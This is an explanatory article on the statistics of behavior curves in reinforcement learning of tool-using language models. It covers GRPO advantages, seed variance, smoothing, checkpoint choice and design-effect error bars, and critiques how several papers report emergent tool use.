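# Seed variance and checkpoint selection in reported behavior curves over reinforcement learning training

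## How a tool-call behavior curve is made

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers, a program scores them, and updating the model's weights makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Research groups use it to train models to call tools, such as a Python interpreter or a search engine. Their papers often include a behavior curve, which plots how frequently the model uses a tool at each stage of training. When the curve rises, some papers call the behavior emergent, meaning that it appeared although nobody rewarded it directly. Chance plays a large part in training, so a curve from a single training run combines the effect of the method with random variation specific to that run.

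In *ToRL*, Li, Zou and Liu (2025) trained mathematical language models to solve competition problems using a Python interpreter. They report that the share of answers containing code rose from 40% to 80% over the first 100 steps of training. If they had trained the same model again with the same data and settings, changing only the random choices, would the share still double within 100 steps, or would it stay near 40% or reach 80% only at step 300? The answer depends on how such training works and how researchers plot its results.

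### The training loop

Training starts with a rule for the reward. In the simplest version, a program compares the model's final answer with the known correct one. By default, Li and colleagues gave +1 for a correct answer, −1 for an incorrect one, and nothing for writing code. In *PRIOR*, Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026) also rewarded only the correctness of the final answer, in models that can zoom in on images and run Python.

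Both groups trained with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an algorithm that Shao, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced. One step of it goes like this. The training program draws a batch of prompts, and for each prompt the current model samples a group of answers. A complete answer, with its tool calls and the tools' replies, is a rollout. The program scores every rollout, subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

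advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A weight update then raises the probability of the text in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for rollouts with a negative one. This completes one step, and the next begins with the updated model and new prompts. Group sizes vary widely. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each question, Li and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 128 problems, and Hu and colleagues sampled 5 answers to each of 512 questions.

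A reward for correct answers can change how often a model uses tools, even when no part of the reward concerns tool use. Suppose the model answers one problem 16 times and gets it right 4 times. With rewards of +1 and −1, the group mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87, so each correct rollout has an advantage of about +1.73 and each incorrect one about −0.58. Suppose also that 6 of the 16 rollouts ran code and 3 of those were correct, while only 1 of the other 10 was correct. The advantages of the code-running rollouts add up to +3.46 and those of the others to −3.46, so the update favors running code. If the rollouts without code had done better than those with it, the update would have favored not running code. If all 16 rollouts are correct, or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem has no effect on the model in that step.

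Hu and colleagues put this in a formula. Let I be the share of rollouts that call a tool, C the accuracy of those rollouts, and D the accuracy of the rollouts that call none. In their idealized model of training, I changes at the rate

I × (1 − I) × (C − D)

The model treats training as continuous and considers one question at a time. Its authors acknowledge that it does not restate GRPO exactly, but it is still a useful guide to the curve shapes to expect. In the model, tool use grows only while rollouts that use tools are more accurate than those that don't. The factor I × (1 − I) is largest when half of the rollouts call a tool and close to zero when almost none or nearly all do. So if the accuracy gap held steady, the share of rollouts that call a tool would rise slowly, then steeply, and then level off. A sharp bend in a curve can therefore appear without a sudden change inside the language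 model.

PPO (proximal policy optimization), the older algorithm from which GRPO derives, repeats the same cycle of sampling, scoring and updating. PPO also trains a second network, the value model, to predict each rollout's reward, and compares the actual reward with the prediction. The value model is typically about as large as the language model. GRPO has no value model and instead compares each rollout's reward with those of other answers to the same prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that practitioners often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt for this reason. Under either algorithm, the model learns from rollouts it has just produced, so chance differences in early rollouts affect later ones.

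A run is one complete pass through this procedure, from a fixed starting model to the last step. The two random elements that matter most are the order in which prompts arrive and the sampling of the answers. A number called the training seed sets both. To get a second run of the same recipe, a researcher changes the seed and trains again from the beginning. An evaluation seed sets only the random choices in testing a finished model, so changing it requires no further training. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at some step so that researchers can test it later.

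The manual page for Hugging Face's open-source *GRPO Trainer* lists its defaults: seed 42, a log entry every 10 steps, a checkpoint every 500 steps, and no testing during training. A user who keeps these defaults gets a single run with about ten logged points over the first 100 steps. Code use in *ToRL* would have finished doubling well before the first checkpoint was saved.

### From rollouts to a plotted line

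A researcher making a curve must first define the behavior, and the definitions in use are not interchangeable. Li and colleagues count answers that contain code. Hu and colleagues count a rollout as tool-using only if it includes at least one attempt to execute a supported tool, which excludes malformed calls and calls to nonexistent tools. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), on reinforcement learning for mathematical reasoning, counts executable calls.

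The definition of a tool call determines how calls are detected. Searching the text for code blocks and counting logged executions can give different counts for the same rollout. In the default setup of *ToRL*, the system executes at most one piece of code per answer and ignores further requests, so an answer with two code blocks counts as two calls in the text but one in the log. If a model learns to format its calls correctly, the execution log will show rising tool use even if the model was attempting calls just as often before.

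The researcher next has to choose which prompts to average over. One option is the training batch, which gives a point at every step and needs no extra rollouts. But each point then rests on different prompts. Hu and colleagues trained on 16,384 questions, 512 per step for 32 steps, so each question appears exactly once and no two points on their training curves share a question. If the batch at step 20 has more questions that tend to prompt a calculation than the batch at step 10, the curve rises even if the model has not changed. Hu and colleagues kept the same question order in all of their runs, which makes the runs easier to compare but does not remove these bumps from any one curve.

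The alternative is a fixed test set. Hu and colleagues also gave their models the same 6,431 questions before and after reinforcement learning. A difference between two points on such a curve cannot come from a change of prompts. The extra testing takes more computation, so these curves usually have fewer points. In a longer run of 64 steps, Hu and colleagues measured tool use at the start and at steps 8, 16, 24, 32, 48 and 64. If a behavior became common between steps 32 and 48, these measurements could not show when in that interval it happened.

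The model may also pick its words differently in fixed tests than in training batches. Li and colleagues sampled at random in training but tested with greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the likeliest next token. Greedy testing can make a gradual change in the model look abrupt. If the model starts a code block with probability 45% on every prompt and otherwise continues in words, the share of responses that start one is 45% under random sampling and zero under greedy decoding. If the probability rises to 55%, the sampled share rises by ten points, while the greedy share jumps to 100%. Real prompts differ, which would spread the jump over a range of training steps, but the change can still look abrupt.

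The researcher repeats the measurement at every step or saved checkpoint and often smooths the result, for example with a moving average, which replaces each point with the mean of its neighbors. The main accuracy plot in *ToRL* uses a window of 16 steps. The researcher then plots the line against training steps up to some horizon, the last step shown. Step counts from different training recipes are hard to compare, because one step covers 2,048 rollouts in *ToRL* and 2,560 in *PRIOR*, and learning rates can differ as well.

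### Three measures of tool use

Researchers summarize tool calls in three main ways. The share of rollouts with at least one call, also labeled the tool initiation rate or coverage, measures how common tool use is. The mean number of calls per rollout includes rollouts without any calls, while the mean among calling rollouts excludes them. The mean per rollout equals the share multiplied by the mean among calling rollouts, so a rise in one factor can hide a fall in the other.

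If three of ten rollouts early in training call a tool four times each, and six of ten late in training call it twice each, both samples contain 12 calls.

| Measure | Early | Late | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of rollouts with at least one call | 30% | 60% | up |
| Mean calls per rollout | 1.2 | 1.2 | none |
| Mean calls among rollouts that call | 4.0 | 2.0 | down |

Depending on the row, an author could describe the same twenty rollouts as growing tool use, steady tool use or shrinking tool use.

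One model in *PRIOR* first learned from demonstrations with at least four tool calls each. On the fixed test questions, reinforcement learning then cut the share of its rollouts with a call from 50.6% to 5.4%, while the mean number of calls among those rollouts rose from 5.59 to 6.32. The mean across all rollouts therefore fell from about 2.8 calls to about 0.3. On the same model's training batches, the mean among rollouts with a call instead fell from roughly four to between 2.3 and 3.5.

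The measures can conflict because the mean among callers describes only the rollouts that still call a tool, and that group changes during training. By the end, it covered about 350 of the 6,431 test questions. Hu and colleagues caution, when discussing accuracy among tool-using rollouts, that different models may call tools on different questions. Even with a fixed test set, the mean among callers can therefore cover different questions at different checkpoints, which makes it the least trustworthy of the three measures for judging whether a model's habits have changed.

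The mean number of calls per rollout doesn't show how calls are distributed across rollouts. *Learning to Use Tools* reports that reinforcement learning raised the mean from below one executable call per rollout to approximately one. At that point, every rollout might make one call, or half might make two and the rest none.

A curve can also plot calls per turn, where a turn is one message from the model. *CUA-Gym* (2026), a study of models that operate a computer, reports an emergent rise from about 1 call per turn to between 1.4 and 1.9, while rollouts became 33% to 45% shorter. If length here means the number of turns, the total number of calls per rollout could have ended anywhere between 0.77 and 1.27 times its starting value, so we can't tell from these figures whether the model made more or fewer calls overall. The curve also depends on which tools are counted. *MLToolBench* (2026),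 which tests models on machine-learning tasks, runs each task five times and counts the rollouts that use a given category of tool. For one 8-billion-parameter model, the average was 3.4 of five for verification tools and 2.5 of five for data-management tools, so the share would be 68% or 50% depending on the category plotted.

### Claims about a run, a recipe or a moment

Authors use behavior curves to support claims of different strength, and they don't always make clear which claim they intend. The most modest claim is that the behavior rose in this run. Data from the run alone can support it if there are enough rollouts early and late to rule out sampling noise, the behavior is defined the same way throughout, and the prompts are the same or at least comparable. The doubling of code use in *ToRL* is large, and it is easy to believe as a claim about that training run.

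A claim that the recipe usually makes the behavior rise also covers runs that may not have been done yet. Supporting it takes several runs with different training seeds, all of them reported, including any in which the curve stayed flat. More rollouts from the same model only measure that model more precisely. The number of runs needed depends on the spread between runs, and one run gives no estimate of that spread. Papers can easily describe a single run as if it showed what the recipe does in general. Li and colleagues, for instance, write that as training steps increase, the proportion of problems the model solves with code "continues to grow". *CUA-Gym* goes further and attributes its rise to the limit on steps per task, which favors models that finish sooner. Supporting that explanation would require runs with a looser limit as well as repeated runs with the original one.

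A claim that a behavior begins at about a certain step makes sense only if the behavior was rare at first. *ToRL* shows a rise in code use but no onset in this sense, because code use started at 40%. Locating an onset requires a rule, such as the first step at which the share passes 50% and stays above it for the next ten steps. It also requires measurements close enough together to apply the rule, and repeated runs to show how far the step moves from one seed to the next. Some of those runs may end before the behavior appears. Leaving them out would make the onset look earlier and more dependable than it is, because any onset in those runs would come after the last step trained.

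## What published curves say about the runs behind them

A plot alone seldom shows how researchers made the curve, which determines whether it can support any of these claims. Authors spread the details across captions, setup paragraphs, appendices and the configuration files in released code. *CUA-Gym*, for example, mentions seeds in its limitations section, far from the curve they affect. A fixed set of questions helps readers find such details.

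### What to ask of a curve

- How many independent runs does the line represent, and which training seeds did they use? A line may show one run, the average of several or the best of several.
- What data does each point rest on? The reader needs the number of prompts, the number of rollouts per prompt, the source of the prompts (training batches or a fixed test set) and the way the model sampled its answers.
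- How many steps did training last, and how many of them does the plot show?
- Did the researchers smooth the line, and over how many steps?
- What does the shaded band mean, if there is one?
- Which checkpoints appear? If the researchers picked the best checkpoint, the result is biased upward.
- What did the reward pay for directly? A behavior that earns reward in itself is not emergent in the sense these papers intend.

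The same runs can produce very different shaded bands, depending on what the band represents. Suppose five runs of a recipe end with tool-use shares whose standard deviation is 10 points. A band of one standard deviation extends 10 points above and below the mean. A band of one standard error, which measures the uncertainty in the mean, extends 4.5 points, and a 95% confidence interval extends about 12. Some bands show the spread across prompts within a single run, which does not measure how much results vary between seeds.

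When a paper doesn't state the number of runs, the researchers may have trained only one model, or they may have trained several and plotted a typical one or the average. Released code can narrow this down, though a configuration file often records a seed and not how many times the researchers launched the training. Published training logs would show more. If the number remains unknown, the reader should treat the curve as evidence from one run.

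### A doubling of code use in 100 steps

Li and colleagues give numbers only for the first 100 steps, when the share of answers with code doubled to 80%, though they describe the share as improving steadily throughout training. *Agent RL Scaling Law* (2025), another paper about models that learn to write code through reinforcement learning, lists a code share of 83% for Li and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model. If the two papers counted in the same way, nearly all of the growth happened in the first 100 steps.

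Li and colleagues don't specify which prompts their curve covers, so they may have counted differently. If it covers training batches, each point is based on 2,048 rollouts. The training set has 28,740 problems and 100 steps use at most 12,800 of them, so probably no problem appears at two points on the curve. If it covers their test benchmarks, each point is based on the same problems, with one greedily decoded answer to each. Sampling noise is too small to explain a 40-point rise in either case, but a change of problems could cause a small bump along the way if the curve covers training batches.

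Li and colleagues mention their 16-step moving average in the caption of the main accuracy plot but mention no smoothing in the caption of the tool-use plot. If they smoothed both plots the same way, the first value in the tool-use plot may already average 16 steps of a rising curve, and code use at the start could have been below 40%.

It is also unclear which model the tool-use plot shows. Li and colleagues trained at least four models with a Python interpreter. Two, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, used the default recipe. Two more of the smaller size tested changes to it: one could run code twice per answer, and the other lost reward when its code failed to run. The interpreter improved accuracy at both sizes, which partly replicates the accuracy gain, but the doubling of code use has no replication because the paper doesn't report code use for each model. Plotting code use for all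 four models would have shown whether it rose under slightly different recipes, without any extra training.

Small differences between these models are hard to interpret. Allowing a second execution raised average accuracy by about 2 points, which Li and colleagues call a significant improvement. The average covers five benchmarks, including the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year. One AIME problem moves the average by about 0.7 points, so three problems would account for the gain. Without a second run of each recipe, nobody can tell whether 2 points is more than a change of seed alone would produce.

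Reported averages are also worth checking against the individual scores. The March 2025 version of *ToRL* reports an average accuracy of 62.1% across the five benchmarks for its 7-billion-parameter model, 14.7 points above the best competing model. The five scores in the same row average 56.1%, which would make the lead 8.7 points. Most of the other models' averages in the table match their scores.

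Li and colleagues also report cognitive behaviors that appeared late in training, including checking an answer with code and repairing code after an error message. They illustrate these two with one example each and give no curve for either. An example shows that the trained model did this at least once, but not how often, and the paper doesn't report how often the untrained model did the same.

Repeating the first 100 steps would have taken fairly little compute. Li and colleagues measured an average of 237 seconds per step on a machine with eight GPUs, with one code execution allowed. At that speed, 100 steps take about 6.6 hours, and three more seeds would take about 20 hours. They don't say which model size they timed, so the larger model could take longer.

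### Six measures from one set of checkpoints

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ReTool*, tracked code use more closely. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on written solutions in which code replaced some of the manual calculation, then applied reinforcement learning with PPO, rewarding only correct final answers. They tested each checkpoint saved during reinforcement learning on AIME 2024 and 2025 and computed six measures from its answers.

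| Measure | Reported change during reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Length of the response | from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000, with a steep fall and then a gentle rise |
| Share of responses with code | upward overall, ending near 98% |
| Lines of code | nearly fivefold |
| Correct pieces of code over the whole test set | from about 1,000 to 5,000 |
| Share of responses whose last piece of code runs | near 100% for correct responses, falling for incorrect ones |
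| Point in the response where code starts | earlier |

To measure accuracy, Feng and colleagues ran the 60 problems from the two competitions 32 times, which gives 1,920 responses per checkpoint. They don't specify whether the behavior measures use all of these responses, but the count of correct code suggests that they do. With 1,920 responses, 5,000 correct pieces of code would mean two to three per response. With only 60, it would mean more than 80 in each response of about 6,000 tokens, which is hardly possible. The points on these curves therefore probably carry little sampling noise for those 60 problems. However, all 32 repetitions test the same trained model, so they don't measure the spread between runs.

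Sampling settings can also sharpen the curve, much as greedy decoding can. These tests used top-p sampling at 0.7, which keeps only the most likely next tokens that together reach 70% of the probability. If the model made a single choice between opening a code block and continuing in words, a probability of code below 30% would give a measured share of zero, and one above 70% would give 100%. Real responses offer many chances to open a code block, so the effect would be less clean, but a model with a final share near 98% could still write code less often under the unrestricted sampling typical of training.

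The paper's text says that 98% of responses contained code at the end of reinforcement learning, but it doesn't give the share at the start. That share may already have been high, because the model had learned to write code from demonstrations. A reader therefore can't assume that the behavior emerged during reinforcement learning, and would have to read the starting value off the plot to calculate the rise. Repeating only the reinforcement learning stage would also not show how much the result depends on chance in the demonstration stage.

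The six measures move in a consistent direction, but they all come from the same responses of the same checkpoints, so their agreement is evidence about only one run. If chance led the model toward longer programs early in that run, lines of code, the amount of correct code and response length could all move together.

At least one of the six can also change while the model's coding behavior stays the same. Among incorrect responses, the share whose last code ran successfully fell during training, and Feng and colleagues take this to suggest that code that fails to run affects the final result. But the model also improved, so its incorrect responses increasingly came from the hardest problems, where code may have failed more often from the start.

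Feng and colleagues compare checkpoints from different points in training. Their model reached 67.0% on AIME 2024 after 400 steps, against 40.0% for a model that trained for 1,080 steps without the interpreter. Their model was at 40.9% after the demonstration stage, so the 400 steps of reinforcement learning added about 26 points. A second starting model trained in the same way reached 72.5%, which supports the accuracy result, but the paper doesn't give behavior curves for that model.

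Feng and colleagues also describe an "aha moment" in which the model notices that its code has failed and repairs it, although they had given it no training data for code self-correction. They support this with a single worked example and, again, give no rate. The demonstrations may also have helped, because the instructions for preparing them, printed in the appendix, require that failed attempts in the original reasoning stay in place. The model had therefore seen solutions that go wrong and recover, though perhaps none in which the code failed. To show that reinforcement learning produced the habit, they would need to count self-corrections before and after that training.

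### A dip, a rise and a scaling law

*Agent RL Scaling Law* reports a more complicated curve. The authors trained general-purpose models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with a Python interpreter and no demonstrations of tool use. The share of answers with code first dipped and then rose strongly. The authors attribute the dip to early difficulty in generating code.

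The formula from Hu and colleagues predicts a dip followed by a rise if answers with code are at first less accurate than answers without it and later become more accurate. By the same formula, the algorithm has little to reinforce when very few rollouts contain code. Recovery from the dip may therefore depend on a few lucky rollouts, and different seeds could plausibly give different results.

A scaling law is normally a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts one quantity from another, such as a model's error from its size. The paper contains no such formula. Its abstract states that key metrics "scale predictably" with training, but its conclusion claims only to have shown the "existence and qualitative nature" of the law and leaves the mathematical form to later work. The paper also cites strong positive correlations between training steps and code use. These add little to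 the plot, because any curve that mostly rises will correlate with the step number, even if it comes from one run that nobody could reproduce.

The repetition across settings is better evidence. The paper reports the dip and rise for different model sizes and for two algorithms, PPO and Reinforce++, which like GRPO works without a value model. It doesn't give the number of runs for each combination, but every new combination also brings new random choices. A pattern that came from one lucky seed would be unlikely to return in most of them. This partial replication makes the paper's rise in code use more credible than a rise shown for one model.

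A table of final results covers nine combinations of model size, algorithm, training data and call limit in which the model trained with the interpreter. Eight of them have a "code ratio" between about 1.6 and 4.1. The ninth, a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a limit of two calls, has a code ratio of 0.073. That model averaged 10.3% on the benchmarks, about the same as a model of the same size trained without the interpreter (10.6%). With a limit of four calls, the same size of model had a code ratio of 2.161 and averaged 16.3%.

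The ninth model seems to have ended training with almost no code use. Perhaps a limit of two calls is too tight for a small model to learn from. Or code use may have dipped and, by chance, never recovered, in which case another seed with the same limit might have succeeded. A few more runs at each limit could separate these explanations. Without them, we know that code use is not certain to rise in every setting, but we can't estimate how often a given recipe fails.

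It is unclear what the code ratio column measures. One model has a ratio of 3.686, which is too high to be the share of answers with code. It is also too high to be the average number of executed calls, because that model was limited to two calls in both training and testing. Elsewhere the paper reports that the average number of calls settles between one and two, and that over 90% of correct answers with code run it only once. The column may count every piece of code the model wrote, including pieces that never ran. Whatever it measures, a ratio about 30 times lower than that of the nearest comparable model points to a real difference in behavior.

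The authors also filtered the training data, keeping only problems where 20% to 80% of the model's 16 answers were correct, which means 4 to 12 answers. They don't specify whether they computed code use before or after this step. If they computed it after, the curve covers only problems of medium difficulty for the model at that point in training. As the model improves, easy problems leave this set and harder ones enter it, so the curve could move even if the model's code use on each problem stayed the same.

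The paper compares four configurations at step 350 in one table and different call limits at step 500 in a plot. Using the same step for every model is fairer than choosing a different step for each, but it still favors recipes that learn quickly. In the paper's experiments with 7 billion parameters, Reinforce++ came close to its best accuracy around step 400, while PPO needed more than 700 steps. At step 500, a Reinforce++ model would have leveled off while a PPO model was still improving.

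A table with four configurations may describe fewer than four runs. Two of the configurations at step 350 share training data and call limits and differ only in top-p, which the authors varied during testing. They appear to be the same trained model under two sampling settings, which would leave three runs.

### Other papers under the same questions

The table below adds two more papers that report a change in tool use. The papers in it are included because they describe tool use over training in some detail, and some of them because they call the change emergent, so the table can't show how common repeated runs are in the field. "No number given" means that the paper's text doesn't give the number of runs, and the researchers may have trained more than one model.

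| Paper | Training on tool use before reinforcement learning | Reported change in tool use | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | none | share of answers with code rose from 40% to 80% | no number given |
| Feng and colleagues | solutions with code | share of answers with code rose to nearly 98% | no number given |
| *Agent RL Scaling Law* | none | share of answers with code dipped, then rose | no number given, but several sizes and two algorithms |
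| *CUA-Gym* | successful demonstrations | calls per turn rose from about 1 to between 1.4 and 1.9 | single seeds for the largest runs |
| Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *OPENTHINKIMG* | demonstrations with and without tools | calls per answer fell from 0.63 to between 0.10 and 0.12 | no number given |

*CUA-Gym* is the only paper in the table that addresses seeds directly. It says that its largest reinforcement learning runs used single seeds because of the cost, and it interprets its results cautiously for that reason. It isn't clear whether this covers the curve of tool calls, which belongs to the smaller of its two models. A caption for the same model's scores refers to a "run-4 checkpoint", which suggests that there were other runs, perhaps with other settings, but the main text doesn't describe them. The paper's "stable 1.4–1.9 band" is the range in which the curve settled, though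 a reader could easily mistake it for a spread across runs.

They are more open about smoothing. In a plot of test scores and rewards, faint lines show the raw values at each step and bold lines show a smoothed version, so a reader can see how much scatter the smoothing removed. That plot compares three runs of the smaller model, with 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 training tasks. The runs with more tasks ended with higher performance, and the authors conclude that more data raises performance. If only chance separated the runs, they would still end in this order one time in six. The order stayed the same throughout training, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because a run that is ahead at one step is likely to be ahead at the next. The size of the gaps is better evidence, but judging it requires knowing how far apart two runs with the same data would end.

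Su and colleagues trained a model with 2 billion parameters to answer questions about charts using tools that, for example, read text or zoom in on part of an image. The average number of calls per answer dropped from 0.63 to between 0.10 and 0.12 after 250 to 300 of the 500 training steps. They interpret this as the model learning to call a tool only when it helps. By the formula from Hu and colleagues, the drop could also mean that the small model used tools badly and its answers with calls were less accurate than its other answers. The starting level also depends on the earlier training, in which about half of the demonstrations used tools.

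An average of at most 0.12 calls means that no more than 12% of answers included one. Yet the finished model answered 59.39% of the test questions correctly, against 51.63% for a model trained without visual feedback from tools. Su and colleagues credit that feedback for the 7.76-point gap. If the model called tools as rarely in the test as it did late in training, about two in three of those calls would have to turn a wrong answer into a correct one to explain the whole gap. Tool feedback during training may also have improved the answers given without tools, or the two runs may have differed partly by chance, which repeated runs of both recipes would test.

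Readers should also compare a paper's abstract with its results section. The abstract of *OPENTHINKIMG* gives a gain of 28.83 points over the model trained only on demonstrations. The results section gives a gain of 13.72 points over that model and 29.83 points over the original model before any of this training.

The amount of data behind each step also varies widely. In *CODESCOUT*, Sutawika, Soni and colleagues (2026) trained models to use terminal commands to find the parts of a codebase that a software issue concerns. Their 4-billion-parameter model trained for 200 steps on 8 issues per step, with 8 rollouts for each issue, and their 14-billion-parameter model trained for 300 steps on 32 issues per step, with 4 rollouts for each. That makes 64 and 128 rollouts per step, compared with 2,048 for Li and colleagues. In a batch of 8 issues, if every rollout on one issue changes its behavior,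 the share of rollouts showing that behavior moves by 12.5 percentage points. The model is also updated while rollouts are still being collected, so a point on the curve can include rollouts from versions up to four steps old.

Sutawika and colleagues also report that in early experiments with the largest model, the reward collapsed to nearly zero late in training because the model often used up its allowed turns without submitting an answer. They then added a bonus for finishing in exactly four turns, the maximum allowed. A final curve would not show the failed runs, and counting only the runs that used the final recipe would make training look more dependable than it was during development. Readers also need to know about the bonus, because it would be the obvious cause if the final model settled at four turns.

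## Noise within one run and what smoothing does to it

Chance moves a point on the curve more when the point averages fewer prompts and rollouts. A model that calls a tool in 40% of its rollouts on average will usually call it in slightly more or less than 40% of a batch of 64, so its curve would go up and down from step to step even if the model stopped changing. Readers can estimate this within-run noise from the batch sizes that many papers report, and a rise needs another explanation only if it exceeds that noise.

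### An error bar for one point

Suppose that rollouts are independent of each other, and that each one contains a tool call with probability p. The standard error of the measured rate, which is the typical distance between the measured rate and p, is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

where n is the number of rollouts. At a rate of 40%, the 2,048 rollouts per step in *ToRL* give a standard error of 1.1 points. About 95% of measured rates fall within two standard errors of the true one, so the points on a flat curve would mostly lie between 38% and 42%.

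The rollouts in a batch are not independent, because answers to the same problem resemble each other. *ToRL* samples 16 answers to each of 128 problems per batch. The model might write code in all 16 answers to a problem with heavy arithmetic and in none of its answers to a short algebra problem. If the problem alone determined whether the model wrote code, the 16 answers would carry no more information than one, and that batch's point on the curve would rest on 128 observations instead of 2,048.

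Health surveys have the same difficulty, because people from one place tend to resemble each other. *Old and new cluster designs in emergency field surveys* gives the standard correction, called the design effect. It multiplies the variance, which is the square of the standard error, by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of rollouts per prompt, and ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between prompts. ρ is 0 if every prompt has the same 40% chance of leading to a tool call, and 1 if 40% of the prompts always lead to a call and the rest never do.

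With 16 rollouts per prompt and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 15 × 0.5 = 8.5. The standard error grows by a factor of √8.5, about 2.9, from 1.1 to 3.2 points. The 2,048 rollouts give the same precision as about 241 independent ones.

The table applies the formula to the batch sizes of several recipes, all at a rate of 40%.

| Data behind one point | Standard error if ρ = 0 | If ρ = 0.5 | If ρ = 1 |
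|---|---|---|---|
| 128 prompts, 16 rollouts each (*ToRL*) | 1.1 points | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 512 prompts, 5 rollouts each (*PRIOR*) | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 32 prompts, 4 rollouts each (*CODESCOUT*, larger model) | 4.3 | 6.8 | 8.7 |
| 8 prompts, 8 rollouts each (*CODESCOUT*, smaller model) | 6.1 | 13.0 | 17.3 |

*PRIOR* has only 25% more rollouts per step than *ToRL*, but at a ρ of 0.5 its standard error is about half as large, because its rollouts cover four times as many prompts. For a fixed number of rollouts, a curve is most precise with many prompts and few rollouts on each. GRPO needs a group of answers to every prompt to calculate advantages, so researchers can't simply use fewer rollouts per prompt during training, but they can when they test checkpoints.

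### How similar rollouts to one prompt are

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against treating repeated answers to the same question as independent. He also measured the effect of grouping in real tests where several questions belong together. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error was 1.34 points when corrected for grouping and 0.44 when uncorrected. With about 16 questions per passage, this threefold difference corresponds to a ρ of roughly 0.5. Answers to an identical prompt could be more or less alike than answers to different questions about one passage.

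Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured ρ for repeated answers by running most of their models 64 times on each question of two benchmarks. GAIA requires reasoning and tool use, and FRAMES requires combining information from several documents. Across models and difficulty levels, ρ ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA and from 0.50 to 0.74 on FRAMES. With ρ in that range, a point based on 128 prompts with 16 rollouts each would have a standard error of 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points at a rate of 40%.

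These values describe whether answers were correct, and ρ for tool calls could differ. A model might have a strong habit of calling a tool on certain kinds of question, which would raise ρ. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) offer a related hint in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*. They trained two small models to call tools, and only about 20% of prompts produced rollouts with differing rewards. Every rollout earned the same reward on the other prompts, so ρ for the reward was probably high.

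The results from Mustahsan and colleagues also show how much the correction matters. On the 53 easiest GAIA questions, GPT-4o with web search gave 3,392 answers, and 22.7% were correct. A formula printed in the paper treats the answers as independent and would give a margin of 1.4 points either way. The paper's results table gives a margin of 8.7 points, about what the correction for 53 groups of 64 answers produces. A reader who used the printed formula would think the result six times as precise as it is.

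Anyone with the individual rollouts can get a sound error bar without estimating ρ by calculating the behavior rate for each prompt, taking the standard deviation of these rates, and dividing it by the square root of the number of prompts. Miller recommends this approach for repeated answers, and *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, implements clustered standard errors for the same purpose. The method also works for the mean number of calls per rollout, where the formula with p × (1 − p) doesn't apply. A few rollouts with many calls can make a mean much noisier than a share, and the spread between prompts reflects this noise.

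The formula is unreliable when a behavior is very rare. If none of 2,048 rollouts contains a tool call, it gives a standard error of zero, although the true rate may be above zero. With independent rollouts, a true rate of up to about 0.15% would produce no calls at least one time in 20. If ρ is 1, that limit rises to about 2.3%, because the batch is then equivalent to 128 independent observations. A model whose curve starts at zero may therefore already show the behavior on a few kinds of prompt.

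### Fixed prompts and small tests

The error bars above include noise from which prompts the training program drew. That is appropriate for a training curve, but on a fixed test set this noise does not affect the change from one checkpoint to the next. Only the noise from sampling answers remains, and its standard error is the uncorrected one multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With 128 fixed prompts, 16 rollouts each and a ρ of 0.5, the standard error is 0.8 points instead of 3.2. The same number of rollouts gives a curve about four times as precise, but it describes the model's behavior only on those 128 prompts.

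Small tests are much less informative. The best-known score in *ToRL* is 43.3% on AIME 2024, or 13 of the 30 problems. With one answer per problem, the standard error is 9 points, and a 95% interval runs from about 26% to 61%. The best existing tool-using model, according to Li and colleagues, solved 8. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend comparing two models on the same questions with McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that exactly one of them solved. The most favorable case for *ToRL* is that its model solved the same 8 problems and 5 more. If the two models were equally good, all 5 differences would still favor the same model one time in 16, which is more often than the conventional threshold of one in 20. The 17-point lead is therefore weak evidence by itself, though the *ToRL* model also led on the other four benchmarks.

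Because Li and colleagues tested with greedy decoding, rerunning the test would in principle show no variation, but the 9-point standard error would remain because it reflects the small number of problems. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, just to reduce noise. In his example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right varies evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Greedy decoding makes the model answer each question either always correctly or always incorrectly. This triples the variance between questions and makes permanent the uncertainty that repeated answers could have averaged away. If the chances instead vary evenly from 33% to 100%, greedy decoding also raises the average score from 67% to 75%, and it can shift a behavior rate in the same way.

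### Which reported changes exceed the noise

The standard error of a difference between two independent points is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. In *ToRL*, code use rises from 40% to 80%. Assuming these figures come from training batches and ρ is 0.5, the standard error of the rise is 4.1 points, about a tenth of the rise itself. Even if ρ is 1, the rise is about seven times its standard error. The fall from 50.6% to 5.4% on 6,431 fixed questions in *PRIOR* is even larger relative to its noise, because with one answer per question neither figure has a standard error above 0.7 points.

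Smaller movements on these curves can come from chance alone. In *ToRL*, if ρ is 0.5, neighboring points have to differ by almost 9 percentage points to fall outside the range that chance covers 95% of the time. Of the 99 neighboring pairs on a 100-point curve, about five will differ by more than that even if the rate never changes. A reader who looks for a cause of the largest bump will usually find one, even if the bump is due to chance.

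With 8 prompts and 8 rollouts per prompt, as for the smaller *CODESCOUT* model, a rise of 20 points between two single steps could easily be noise, because the standard error of that difference is about 18 points. Averaging ten steps at the start and ten at the end would reduce the standard error to about 6 points, provided the model changes little within each group of ten, and a 20-point rise would then be convincing. A paper with noisy batches can therefore still show a rise by comparing long stretches of training, but it can support few claims about single steps.

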